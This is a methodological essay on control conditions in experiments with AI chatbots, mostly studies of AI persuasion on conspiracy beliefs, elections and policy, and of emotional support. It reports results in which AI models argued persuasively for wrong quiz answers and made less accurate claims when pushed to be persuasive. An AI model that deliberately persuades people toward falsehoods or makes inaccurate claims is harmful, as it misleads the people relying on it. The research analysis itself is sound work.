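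The averages for all fifteen theories are harder to interpret. Belief fell by 3.1 points in the treated group and rose by 1.6 in the control group, so about a third of the 4.7-point difference comes from the controls becoming more conspiratorial. If answering the questions twice caused that rise, it would have happened in the treated group too, and subtracting it is correct. But if the control chats caused it, perhaps because complaining about the medical system makes people suspicious, the comparison overstates the effect of the AI's arguments. Distinguishing these explanations would require a group that had no conversation.

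This control is stronger than most because everyone wrote out their theory and their evidence before random assignment, so both groups had thought about their views at least once. After that, only the treated group kept thinking about the theory. A separate experiment in the 2026 study gives some idea of how much this matters. An AI told to persuade people without using evidence or reasoning reduced belief by 3.8 points, while the usual version reduced it by 10.9. Both versions kept participants on the subject and told them that the theory was false. Most of the effect therefore seems to need evidence, although the interval for the gap between the two versions was wide (about 3 to 11 points).

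Demand effects are a less likely explanation than they might seem. Participants who only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to keep it up for two months, though the follow-up came from the same study and people may have wanted to be consistent. In 2026, Costello and colleagues also told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Those participants' belief fell by 9.1 points, no more than in the group that wasn't told. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so a modest demand effect is still possible.

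### Two advocates and no neutral topic

An experiment on persuasion can also omit a neutral conversation. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. They did this before the US presidential election of 2024 and before national elections in Canada and Poland the following year. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the chatbots strengthened the views of people who already supported the chatbot's candidate, but seemed even better at persuading people who had opposed that candidate.

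When an experiment tests chatbots that argue for opposite sides, each chatbot's group can serve as the comparison for the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that voters who start out against candidate A rate A at 34 after talking with A's chatbot and 29 after talking with B's. The 5-point difference is the effect of talking with one side's chatbot instead of the other's. It doesn't show how much either chatbot changed the rating. If similar voters would have rated A at 30 after chatting about cats, A's chatbot raised the rating by 4 points and B's lowered it by 1. If they would have rated A at 33, A's chatbot raised it by 1 and B's lowered it by 4. A regulator who worries that only one party will have a persuasive chatbot needs the off-topic group, but one who expects both parties to have them probably doesn't.

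The finding about opponents also depends on the comparison. Opponents have more room than supporters to move towards a candidate. When people are chosen for extreme ratings, regression to the mean also tends to raise the low ratings and lower the high ones, whatever the chatbot does. Measured only as a change from the starting point, converting opponents would therefore look easier than reinforcing supporters, even if the chatbot were equally good at both. Comparing opponents with other opponents who were randomly assigned to a different conversation removes the effect of regression to the mean, but opponents still have more room to move than supporters.

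Using two advocates allows both groups to have the same expectations. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in these experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. If researchers give someone that warning and the AI then asks about firefighters, the person will realise they are in the control group.

The baseline also matters when comparing studies. Lin and colleagues describe their effects as larger than those of typical video adverts. If two opposing advocates are equally persuasive, the difference between them is twice the effect of either one against a neutral conversation, so a fair comparison with an advert needs the same kind of baseline on both sides. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that, in the same research, support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics rose by nearly fifteen points among sceptics when the chatbot argued for it.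 The choice of baseline is unlikely to explain a rise that large, but some of it could be regression to the mean if the figure is only a change from before the chat.

### When the other topic isn't neutral

The American medical system is a poor neutral topic for someone whose conspiracy theory is about vaccines. Within a few messages that person may bring up the theory, and the AI may well correct it. That participant has then received some of the treatment despite being in the control group, which shrinks the measured effect. If this happened to a tenth of the controls and they got the treatment's full effect, a true effect of 13 points would be measured as 11.7.

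Researchers can find such cases by reading the transcripts or having a model classify them. But dropping them would unbalance the groups, because people who steer a chat about hospitals towards vaccines are probably the most committed believers. Preventing the drift is safer. Researchers can tell the AI to return to its topic, or rule out topics close to what each participant wrote before random assignment.

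Some outcomes respond to almost any friendly conversation. A better mood could easily make people less lonely, though it is unlikely to change what they think about the moon landing. Suppose that Omar's supportive companion reduces loneliness by 6 points compared with no conversation, and that chatting about films with an ordinary chatbot reduces it by 4. The 2-point difference is a fair estimate of what the companion's supportive manner and description add, but a journalist could easily report it as proof that talking to chatbots hardly helps lonely people. The same problem arises when the outcome is trust in AI, such as whether people would take advice from a chatbot. Ten minutes of pleasant chat on any subject may increase that trust, and a comparison with an off-topic control will leave out that part of the effect.

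People also enjoy some topics more than others. Arguing about a cherished theory may be less enjoyable than arguing about cats, and in the 2026 conspiracy experiment, 5.1% of the people assigned to argue about their theory left before the final rating, compared with 2.4% of those assigned an off-topic chat. When Costello and colleagues assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind, the effect was still 12.5 points. A dull control topic can also cause problems, because bored controls may rush through the final questions or quit.

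The hardest problem to fix is that participants guess what the researchers want. In experiments on sycophancy by Rathje and colleagues, the control group talked about pets. A participant who answers questions about gun control, talks about pets for ten minutes, and then gets the same questions again can work out that the pets were filler, and may just repeat the earlier answers. Someone who spent the ten minutes discussing guns may think that the researchers hope for a change. In the earlier equation, D(control) is then close to zero and D(AI) isn't, so the result includes the difference between them.

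One solution is to give both groups a conversation that could be the treatment. Half the participants could hear an AI argue for the congestion charge and the other half for later school hours, with everyone rating both policies before and after. Each group is then the off-topic control for the other, and neither can easily tell which of its answers should change. The AI also uses the same persuasive manner with both groups, which it would not do if the control were a chat about pets. The design works only if arguing for one policy doesn't change opinions of the other. If the AI defends both policies by talking about children's health, its case for the charge could also shift opinion on school hours, and the measured effect would be too small.

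### Many topics instead of one

In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues found no significant differences between the three control topics and combined them. This is limited evidence that the topics had similar effects, because each had only about 100 people, and a comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Using three topics was still a good idea, because any peculiarity of one topic affects only a third of the control group.

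Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, take this idea much further. They reviewed published survey experiments and found that researchers used placebos inconsistently, with little evidence to guide them. A placebo is supposed to account for what they call nonspecific effects, the effects of incidental features of the experiment, such as having to read something. Researchers who don't know exactly what those effects are can't know which placebo matches them, so Porter and Velez recommend averaging over many placebos. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 5,000 placebo texts and tested them in two experiments with 2,975 people.

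Suppose that control topics shift the outcome by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A study that uses one topic will typically miss the average across topics by 2 points, and recruiting more people won't reduce this error, because they all discuss the same topic. With k topics the typical error is 2/√k, or about 1.2 points for three topics and 0.2 for a hundred. This reduction is important in a study of a 3-point effect.

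Sampling topics also leaves researchers less freedom to pick a favorable control. When a paper reports only one topic, a reader can't easily rule out that the researchers tried four in pilot studies and kept the one that made the treatment look best. Sampling is even easier with chatbots than with texts, since only one line of the AI's instructions has to change.

Averaging can't remove a shift that all the topics share. If chatting with an AI about anything raises trust in AI by 1 point, trust will also be 1 point higher on average across 5,000 chats. A model that invents topics freely will occasionally produce one about the outcome itself, and screening those out brings back some of the researcher's judgement. The estimand becomes the effect relative to an average topic from the list, so a study should publish the list. I expect twenty or thirty screened topics to capture most of the benefit.

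### Comparing only the people who would reply

An off-topic conversation also helps in field experiments where many people never answer, like the one on Reddit. Researchers can invite the control group to that conversation, see who replies, and compare them with the people who reply in the treatment group, instead of dividing the difference between the full groups by the compliance rate.

Political scientists worked out this design for door-to-door canvassing. *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments* (Nickerson, 2005) describes an experiment before the 2002 primaries in Denver that assigned households to hear an appeal to vote, an appeal to recycle, or nothing. Because of rain and a shortage of volunteers, canvassers reached only 17% of the people they were looking for. Among those they reached, 47.7% of the people who heard about voting voted, compared with 39.1%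 of those who heard about recycling. The estimated effect was therefore 8.6 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 4.1. Using the households that heard nothing as the control gave an estimate of 13.2 points with a standard error of 10.0, even though that analysis included 3,398 people instead of 562.

*The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) gives the general formulas. Suppose N people are assigned, half to each group. Let A be the share who comply and σ² the variance of the outcome.

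1. With a no-contact control, the difference between the two full groups has a variance of 4σ²/N. Dividing the difference by A to get the effect on compliers divides its variance by A², which gives 4σ²/(NA²).
2. With a placebo conversation, researchers compare only the NA people who reply. The variance is 4σ²/(NA).
3. For equal precision, the placebo design therefore needs A times as many people. At a compliance rate of 25%, that is a quarter.

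The table shows what this means for a study that wants a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations when 25% of people comply.

| | No-contact control | Placebo conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 25,600 | 6,400 |
| People invited to talk | 12,800 | 6,400 |
| People surveyed afterwards | 25,600 | 1,600 |

The number of surveys falls to a sixteenth because researchers don't have to survey the people who didn't reply. Broockman and colleagues give an example in which each attempted contact costs $3 and each of two follow-up surveys costs $5. They calculate that the placebo cuts these costs by 88%. The saving shrinks as compliance rises. In the second wave of the Reddit experiment, where about 75% of people answered the chatbot, a placebo chat would have reduced the number of participants needed by only a quarter.

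Leaving out people who don't reply looks like the mistake of selecting participants after random assignment. It is safe here only under three assumptions, which Nickerson sets out:

- The same kinds of people comply in both groups.
- The placebo has no effect on the outcome.
- The same kinds of people drop out of both groups later.

The first assumption is plausible if the groups have had identical treatment up to the moment that counts as compliance. In canvassing, that moment comes when people open the door and identify themselves, before they hear about voting or recycling. A chatbot should likewise send everyone the same invitation and first message, and reveal the topic only after they reply. If one invitation mentions the congestion charge and the other mentions pets, they will attract different people. Counting only people who sent five messages as compliers would also be a mistake,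 because the topic affects who gets that far.

Nickerson points out that satisfying one of the first two assumptions makes it harder to satisfy the other. Someone studying political documentaries could show the control group the romantic comedy *Shakespeare in Love*, which is unlikely to change anyone's politics, but the people who sit through it will differ from those who sit through a political documentary. The people who sit through another political film would be more similar, but that film might change their opinions. Broockman and colleagues recommend a survey before the conversation, which lets researchers check whether the people who replied in each group held similar views at the start. They combined this survey with a placebo conversation about recycling to test canvassing about abortion, and obtained a precise estimate of no effect.

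### Four weeks of personal or non-personal chat

Over several weeks, chatting with an AI about an unrelated topic itself becomes a habit. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analyse a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to daily prompts about personal matters, daily prompts about non-personal matters, or conversations about anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants chose whom they would want to talk to about personal issues, and could pick both a chatbot and a human.

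| Group | Chose AI, before → after | Chose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The non-personal group had the same daily reminders, the same surveys and a month of practice with the same chatbot, and its members also knew they were in a study of AI. If any of these had been enough to make people want to confide in a chatbot, the non-personal group should have wanted to as well. The groups also kept to different topics. A classifier labelled 43% of conversations in the personal group as emotional support, and almost none in the non-personal group. So the content of the conversations seems to matter, although the trial can't show whether the change came from the AI's sympathetic replies or from thinking about personal problems every day.

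The trial can't show the effect of daily ChatGPT use because everyone in it used ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues report that the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9% across all participants and attribute the rise to the conversations, but this is a before-and-after comparison with no control. If the share would have stayed the same over that month without ChatGPT, personal chats raised it by 11.6 points and non-personal chats lowered it by 1.2. If it would have risen by 5 points anyway, perhaps because friends were recommending AI, personal chats raised it by only 6.6 points and non-personal chats lowered it by 6.2. The difference between the groups is 12.8 points in both cases.

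The second possibility is plausible, because four weeks of set questions on impersonal subjects might teach people to think of ChatGPT as a reference book. The open group's results give some reason to suspect this. Its preference for AI rose almost as much as the personal group's, although only about 10% of its conversations were for emotional support. Perhaps a few such conversations are enough to cause the rise, or perhaps the non-personal prompts held back a change that ordinary use would have produced.

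Another concern is that the groups differed before the trial, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group chose AI. If the three groups were about the same size, chance would produce differences this large only about 4 times in 1,000. The analysis included 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and many of the exclusions were for missed tasks or low use, which happened after assignment. People who dislike confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to give up when the daily prompts asked them to do it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial preference, which addresses the gap itself but doesn't help if the people who stayed in the personal group were also the most open to being persuaded.

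## A text to read or a search to run

People who chat about holidays never see the case for a congestion charge. Comparing them with Ruth can't show whether she needed a conversation to change her mind or would have changed it after reading the same facts. A static text control, which people read but can't answer, can show this if the text makes the same case as the chatbot. The estimand is then

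E[Y(conversation)] − E[Y(text with the same content)]

which is what conversation adds to the content. A control group with no relevant text gives the effect of content and conversation together. In the invented example, the persuasive chatbot's effect was 5 points compared with a text and 9 compared with an off-topic chat.

It is difficult to write a control text with the "same content" as a conversation, because what the AI writes depends on what each person says. Researchers often settle for a text by the same model on the same subject.

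### A 200-word message against a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues made this comparison in their 2025 persuasion experiments, run in three rounds in the UK. They report 76,977 participants, but some people joined more than one round, so there were 42,357 different people. Each person rated one of 707 policy positions from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in writing. An AI model then argued for that position, whatever the person thought of it. The 19 models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, two of the most advanced of early 2025.

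The study's main aim was to find out what makes an AI persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasion, while giving the AI personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%.

The control group for these effects talked with an AI about something non-political, such as dogs, office work or Android phones. In one part of the first round, 19% of the controls read a non-political text instead. Two other groups, of 1,503 and 926 people, read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. The table gives the results in points, with 95% intervals for the comparison between formats.

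| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Message compared with the control group | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Conversation compared with the message | 2.94 (1.45 to 4.43) | 3.60 (2.55 to 4.65) |

Conversation had a larger immediate effect, but a message that takes about a minute to read had roughly two thirds as much. A reader who saw only the comparison with the non-political control could easily have credited the whole effect to the AI's skill in conversation.

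Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in the first round for their opinions again a month later. These are the effects of GPT-4o, compared with the control group, among people who answered both times:

| | Immediately | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.80 | 3.17 |
| Message | 6.05 | 3.00 |
| Difference | 2.75 | 0.17 |

The researchers present the 3.17 points, 36% of the original effect, as evidence that AI conversation can change attitudes durably. The evidence supports this when the comparison is a chat about dogs. But the message kept about half of its effect, and after a month the conversation had almost no advantage over it. The uncertainty is nearly 2 points either way, so a small lasting advantage is still possible.

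The reason the advantage faded is unclear. People may have forgotten the extra arguments they heard in conversation. They may also have moved their ratings a little further to be polite to a partner that had just tried for nine minutes to convince them, which would be a demand effect.

### Length, facts and strategy

These results are good evidence that replacing a 200-word AI message with an AI conversation adds about 3 points of immediate persuasion among people willing to talk. They are much weaker evidence that conversation is a better way to present the same argument, because the people who talked got more of nearly everything. Those who talked with GPT-4o in the first round received about nine messages and wrote seven or eight of their own. The AI in the conversations also followed one of eight randomly assigned persuasion strategies, while the message had no assigned strategy. Some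 strategies worked better than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible and others worked worse, so it is hard to tell which format this difference favoured.

The number of facts is the most obvious rival explanation. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence, its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 under the plain instruction. They used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.76, though the interval was wide (0.05 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

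At 0.30 points per claim, a conversation would need about ten more claims than the message to explain the 2.94-point gap between the formats. The average conversation in the experiments had only 5.6 claims, so the number of claims probably can't explain the whole gap unless the conversations with GPT-4o had far more than average. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 comes from comparing strategies that differ in more than the number of claims.

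A longer conversation doesn't seem to be enough on its own either. In a strategy called deep canvassing, the AI draws out people's views and reflects them back before offering arguments. In the first round, when the AI had no personal information about them, people sent on average 7.9 messages to an AI using this strategy and 6.8 to one that concentrated on facts. But deep canvassing was less persuasive than the plain instruction. Similarly, in the 2026 conspiracy experiment, an AI that argued without evidence had only about a third of the usual effect. Both findings suggest that conversation without facts persuades weakly. They don't show how well facts would persuade without conversation, since everyone in both comparisons had a conversation.

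### Two experiments in which a message did as well

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried to keep the argument the same while changing the format. They ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and another on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom, with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to move people away from their existing opinion in one of four ways:

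- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's background and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the AI asked questions to help people persuade themselves and had instructions not to introduce new arguments.

The control groups either chatted with the AI about board games for six turns or read a message about board games. Compared with them, the treatments generally moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation did significantly better than the generic message. The motivational interview, which like deep canvassing gave people plenty of attention but few facts, was often the least persuasive treatment and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration.

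Argyle and colleagues checked that the argument had stayed the same across formats by having GPT-4o summarize the AI's case to each person in one sentence, then mapping the sentences by meaning. The summaries from the different formats overlapped heavily, although the full texts did not. This is a better check than most studies offer, but it can't rule out differences in the amount of evidence. If an AI argues that a policy would help the economy, the one-sentence summary will be much the same whether the AI gives one statistic or eight.

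These results may conflict with the British ones less than they seem to, although Hackenburg and colleagues describe the contrast as sharp. In the British experiments, conversation increased the message's effect by about half. Half of a 3-point effect is 1.5 points, which is about the smallest difference that Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect. They could therefore have missed an advantage of the same relative size, although they did not see one in their estimates.

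The experiments also differed in other ways that could matter. Argyle and colleagues stopped every conversation after six turns, chose two of the most divisive subjects in American politics, and always had the AI argue against the participant's view unless that view was neutral. The British participants could continue for up to ten turns, and the AI often argued for something they already partly agreed with. Conversation probably has some immediate advantage over a short message, since Hackenburg and colleagues found one with two different models. It is still unclear whether conversation has any advantage over a text with equally rich content.

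The board-game controls are useful for another reason. If chatting with an AI changed political ratings whatever the topic, then comparing a political chat with a political text would count that change as part of the benefit of conversation. Researchers who have both kinds of control can remove it by subtracting twice:

(political chat − off-topic chat) − (political text − off-topic text)

Argyle and colleagues found no significant difference between their two control groups and combined them, so the correction would probably have been small in their case. It could be much larger for loneliness or trust in AI.

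### Matching the content

The simplest way to make a text more comparable is to make it as long as the AI's side of a conversation. The two can still differ in content, because much of what a chatbot writes is greetings, questions and restatements of what the user just said. In the 2026 comparison with human debaters, the AI sent each person roughly 1,900 words at full speed. An essay of that length could fit many more arguments, and a lot of people would skim it.

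Researchers can match the number of claims instead. They can extract the claims from pilot conversations and have the model used in those conversations write a text with a typical number of them. AI makes the counting cheap, and GPT-4o's counts in the British experiments correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. The claims should also be about equally accurate. In those experiments, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to focus on facts, and 78% of the time otherwise. If the control group reads a carefully checked leaflet while the chatbot's claims go unchecked, the comparison measures the effect of inaccurate claims as well as the effect of conversation.

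A yoked text matches the content most closely. Each person in the control group reads the transcript of another participant's conversation, or a summary of it. If the researchers hand out the transcripts at random, the readers as a group see the same arguments, in the same amounts and with the same mistakes, as the people who talked. Suppose transcript readers in Ruth's experiment rate the congestion charge at 57 on average, compared with 55 for people who read the leaflet and 60 for people who talk with the chatbot. Having the conversation rather than reading one then adds 3 points. The other 2 points of the chatbot's 5-point lead over the leaflet come from reading a transcript instead of a leaflet, perhaps because the transcript contains more.

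Those 3 points still combine several effects, including that of tailoring. The chatbot answered Ruth's worry about driving to work, but the person who reads her transcript may cycle. Researchers can reduce this mismatch by pairing people who started with similar ratings and gave similar reasons for them, or by having the AI write a text for each reader based on the reasons the reader gave beforehand. The evidence so far suggests that this kind of tailoring adds little. Personal information added only 0.4 points in the British experiments, and Argyle and colleagues' tailored message did no better than their generic one. But an AI in a live conversation can also answer an objection that the person only thinks of halfway through, and neither result measures how much that adds.

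Ruth also had to put her view into words and defend it, while the reader of her transcript did not. The researchers could ask readers to stop after each of the AI's messages and type what they would have answered, even though nobody will respond. That would equalize much of the effort and make the reading time more similar. It wouldn't make readers feel heard, because the AI would still be responding to somebody else. Feeling heard may matter little for opinions about a congestion charge, but it could be most of the effect on Omar's loneliness, and reading a yoked transcript of a stranger being comforted might even make him feel worse.

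A transcript also shows the reader another person's reaction, which the original conversation did not. If Ruth ends by admitting that the chatbot has a point, her reader sees an ordinary commuter change her mind, which may itself be persuasive. A summary of the AI's arguments avoids this problem, but it loses detail and is more like a leaflet than a conversation. Running both versions would be worthwhile if the study is large enough.

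To yoke participants, researchers should first collect a batch of transcripts, then randomly assign new participants to talk or to read. They should keep the transcripts of people who gave up early, since otherwise readers would see only the conversations of the most interested participants. If many people read the same transcript, their answers aren't independent, so the analysis has to treat them as a cluster.

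### Directions that beat a chatbot

A text can also be a better tool than the chatbot it replaces. In the HPV vaccine trial, the government's materials did at least as well as two chatbots. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for a practical task. Its 470 American participants imagined arriving in a foreign city without their phone or documents and had to find their embassy on a map. About a third of them clicked through written directions one step at a time. The others had to ask NAVI, a GPT-4.1 chatbot with either a friendly or a curt manner.

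Of the people who used the friendly chatbot, 76% found the embassy, compared with 62% of those who used the curt one. People with written directions did better than either group. Derner and colleagues suggest that conversation creates extra work, because people have to think of questions and interpret the answers while looking at a map that already shows most of what they need. They limit this conclusion to tasks like theirs.

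Even that conclusion may be too strong, because the two formats gave people different information. The written directions told everyone that the correct church was the tallest one, and that a large coat of arms distinguished the town hall from the hotel next to it. NAVI had instructions to give these details only if asked. Someone who didn't realize that the map had more than one church could follow NAVI's directions and end up in the wrong place. The study therefore compares complete instructions with a guide that withholds some details unless asked, and few people would choose such a guide in real life.

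This design was reasonable for the researchers' main purpose, which was to compare the two manners. They included the written directions mainly to check that the task worked and didn't favour men or women. The same control is a poor basis for judging whether a chatbot is worth having, because NAVI wasn't free to give its best directions. A yoked text, containing the directions somebody else had obtained from NAVI, would also help. If people who read it failed as often as people who talked with NAVI, missing information would be the likely cause. If the readers did much better, the effort of conversation would be a more convincing explanation.

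The two chatbots also had different instructions about helping users. The friendly version was told to go over the route again if someone seemed confused, while the curt version was told not to clarify anything. Some of the 14-point gap (interval 4 to 24) could come from that help rather than the friendly tone.

### Searching instead of asking

People who don't ask an AI for information often search the internet instead. In a search control, participants get the same question and the same amount of time as the AI group but look for the answer themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, used this control in experiments on political knowledge and found that people who researched political issues by talking with an AI learned about as much as people who searched the internet. For anyone worried that voters are replacing search engines with chatbots, this comparison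 is more informative than one with a leaflet, because few voters who stop using a chatbot will have a suitable leaflet to read.

A search control doesn't match the content that the two groups see. One participant may read an encyclopedia and another a party's website, so researchers can't tell from equal averages whether the two groups learned the same things. For example, the AI might save people time but make more mistakes, and the two effects could cancel out. Even if both groups learn the same amount, their opinions may be influenced differently, since a chatbot can present accurate facts selectively. Researchers can look for such differences by recording people's searches and the pages they open, but people choose what to open, so comparisons between readers of different pages aren't randomized.

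The AI built into search engines is also a problem. If most people in the control group read only the AI-written answer above the links, the study compares one AI with another. Researchers can block these answers, or leave them on as part of usual practice and report how many people saw one.

### What people would really do instead

The realistic alternative to an AI depends on who starts the exchange. People with a question of their own would usually run a search, or follow written instructions if good ones already exist. A campaign trying to reach people who haven't asked anything would use a leaflet or an advert, and many of those people would otherwise have read nothing about the subject. For them, the realistic control is no text, and a static-text control mainly helps to explain the result.

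Experiments also make both formats look more effective than they would be outside the experiment, because participants have agreed to read or to talk. Suppose that a campaign posts the congestion-charge leaflet to everyone in the city and 30% read it, while 10% accept an invitation to talk with the chatbot. If those people respond like the participants in the invented ratings, the leaflet raises average support by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points and the chatbot by 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. The campaign would do better with the leaflet, even though the chatbot is twice as persuasive per person reached. To measure the effect across the whole city, researchers would have to randomize the offer of a leaflet or a conversation and let people ignore it.

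## A human conversation partner

A campaign without a chatbot could send somebody to argue for the congestion charge, and Omar could text a classmate instead of a companion app. In a human-partner control, participants talk with a person who takes the role that the AI has in the treatment group. The estimand is

E[Y(AI)] − E[Y(person in the same role)]

A positive value means that the outcome is higher with the AI than with the person, not that either of them raises it. If a chatbot lowered support for the charge by 1 point and a canvasser lowered it by 4, the value would be +3 points, but the campaign should use neither because both reduce support.

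"A person" is also a much vaguer description than "GPT-4 with these instructions". The person might be a bored stranger or a champion debater, might type slowly, and might become friends with the participant.

### Who replies and who people think is replying

Replacing an AI with a person usually changes both who writes the replies and who the participant believes is writing them. Researchers can separate the two effects by varying them independently, which gives four groups. These invented numbers are average drops in loneliness after a conversation, on Omar's 100-point scale.

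| | Participants think it is a person | Participants think it is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person replies | 8 | 5 |
| An AI replies | 9 | 6 |

In either column, the AI's replies reduce loneliness by 1 point more than the person's. In either row, believing that the partner is an AI makes the reduction 3 points smaller. A study in which everyone knows the truth compares the bottom right cell with the top left, where the person does better by 2 points. Someone could easily conclude that the AI's messages were less comforting, although in this example they were better.

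A university choosing between a chatbot and a buddy scheme needs that honest comparison, because it would have to tell students which one they were getting. A legislator who wants to make chatbots disclose that they are AI needs the comparison in the bottom row. A scientist who wants to know whether AI is good at writing comforting messages needs the comparisons within the columns.

The two effects won't always simply add together, because in a live conversation the label can also change how people write and therefore what replies they get.

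### Debates with strangers and with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 online debates with 900 Americans on questions such as whether students should have to wear uniforms. Each participant had to defend a randomly chosen side for ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half of the conditions, the opponent knew six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

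The table compares each kind of opponent with a person who had no such facts. The figures are changes in the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent's side afterwards.

| Opponent | Change in odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Person with personal data | −16% (−42% to +23%) |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% (−16% to +77%) |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% (+26% to +161%) |

An 81% increase means odds of 1.81 to 1, and 1.81 / 2.81 is about 64%. So when one of the two opponents was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 with personal data about 64% of the time.

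That comparison changes two things at once, because the AI had personal data and the person didn't. If neither has the data, GPT-4's lead is 22%, which could easily be chance. If both have it, the estimates imply that the odds are about 2.15 times as high with GPT-4 (1.81 / 0.84). Part of this gap is there because people, who had only a few minutes to think of a use for the data, apparently did slightly worse with it.

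The original article also reported that personal data made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explained that this was a calculation error. With the correct reference category, the data raised the odds by 49%, with an interval from −3% to +128% (p = 0.07). The study still shows an advantage over an uninformed human opponent, but no longer shows that personalization caused it.

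The human opponents weren't a neutral baseline either. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants on average moved towards the side they had been defending. Arguing for that side may have persuaded them, or their opponents may have annoyed them. No participants argued without an opponent or answered the question twice without debating, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4's lead came from persuading people and how much from provoking less resistance.

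Participants knew they might be debating either a person or an AI, but about 75% of those who faced GPT-4 thought afterwards that their opponent was an AI, compared with 48% of those who faced a person. People who thought they had debated an AI also moved further towards their opponent's position. When Salvi and colleagues adjusted for this belief, the 81% fell only to 70%. But people formed the belief during the debate, so this adjustment has the same flaw as adjusting for conversation length. Randomizing the label would have been a better test.

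Human partners can also secretly use AI. The researchers excluded and replaced 20 debates in which a participant had apparently used a language model or plagiarized, and another 13 with incomplete or unacceptable answers. Removing people who wrote only a few words makes the remaining human opponents better than typical recruits. The effect is probably small, since only 33 debates were excluded and the final sample had 600, but it would favour the humans.

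### Persuaders with money at stake

Salvi and colleagues paid their debaters a fixed fee, whether or not they won the argument. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that unmotivated human persuaders can make an AI look better than it is. In their experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned more for correct answers. One group took it alone. The others could chat during each question with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The persuader argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. The human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

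| | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the truth | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

A third group took the quiz alone and got 70.2% right, which makes the results much easier to interpret. When arguing for the truth, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points and the human persuaders raised it by 7.8. The difference is only 4.4 points, but Claude's effect was more than 50% larger. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, nearly twice the 7.8 points for the human persuaders.

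The study's main result also needs to be compared with a baseline. Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader wanted 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human, a difference of 7.6 points (interval 4.7 to 10.6). Since the persuader argued for each of the two answers about equally often, someone who ignored every message would still have complied about half the time. Claude gained 17.5 points above that baseline and the humans gained 9.9, a larger proportional difference than the one between the raw rates.

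Claude's advantage also depended on the length of the session. It led by about 13 points on the first question and lost about 1 point with each further question, while the human persuaders' persuasiveness stayed the same throughout. A study with one question would have found a much bigger advantage for AI, and one with thirty might have found none. Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust Claude after catching it defending a wrong answer.

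In a second study, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3 but had no time to recruit new human persuaders. They instead compared it with the humans from the first study, using only the question types that both studies included. Compliance was 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with the humans (p = 0.07). Nobody had randomly assigned people to one study or the other, so the difference could partly reflect differences between the two groups of quiz takers. Each study also had a group that took the quiz alone, and comparing each persuader with the solo group from the same study, on the shared question types, would have removed at least some of that problem.

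### How good the human has to be

Paying people to persuade doesn't make them good at it. The human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question. When a developer says its chatbot is no more persuasive than a human, or a critic says it is more persuasive, it is reasonable to ask how skilled the humans in the comparison were and how much they wrote.

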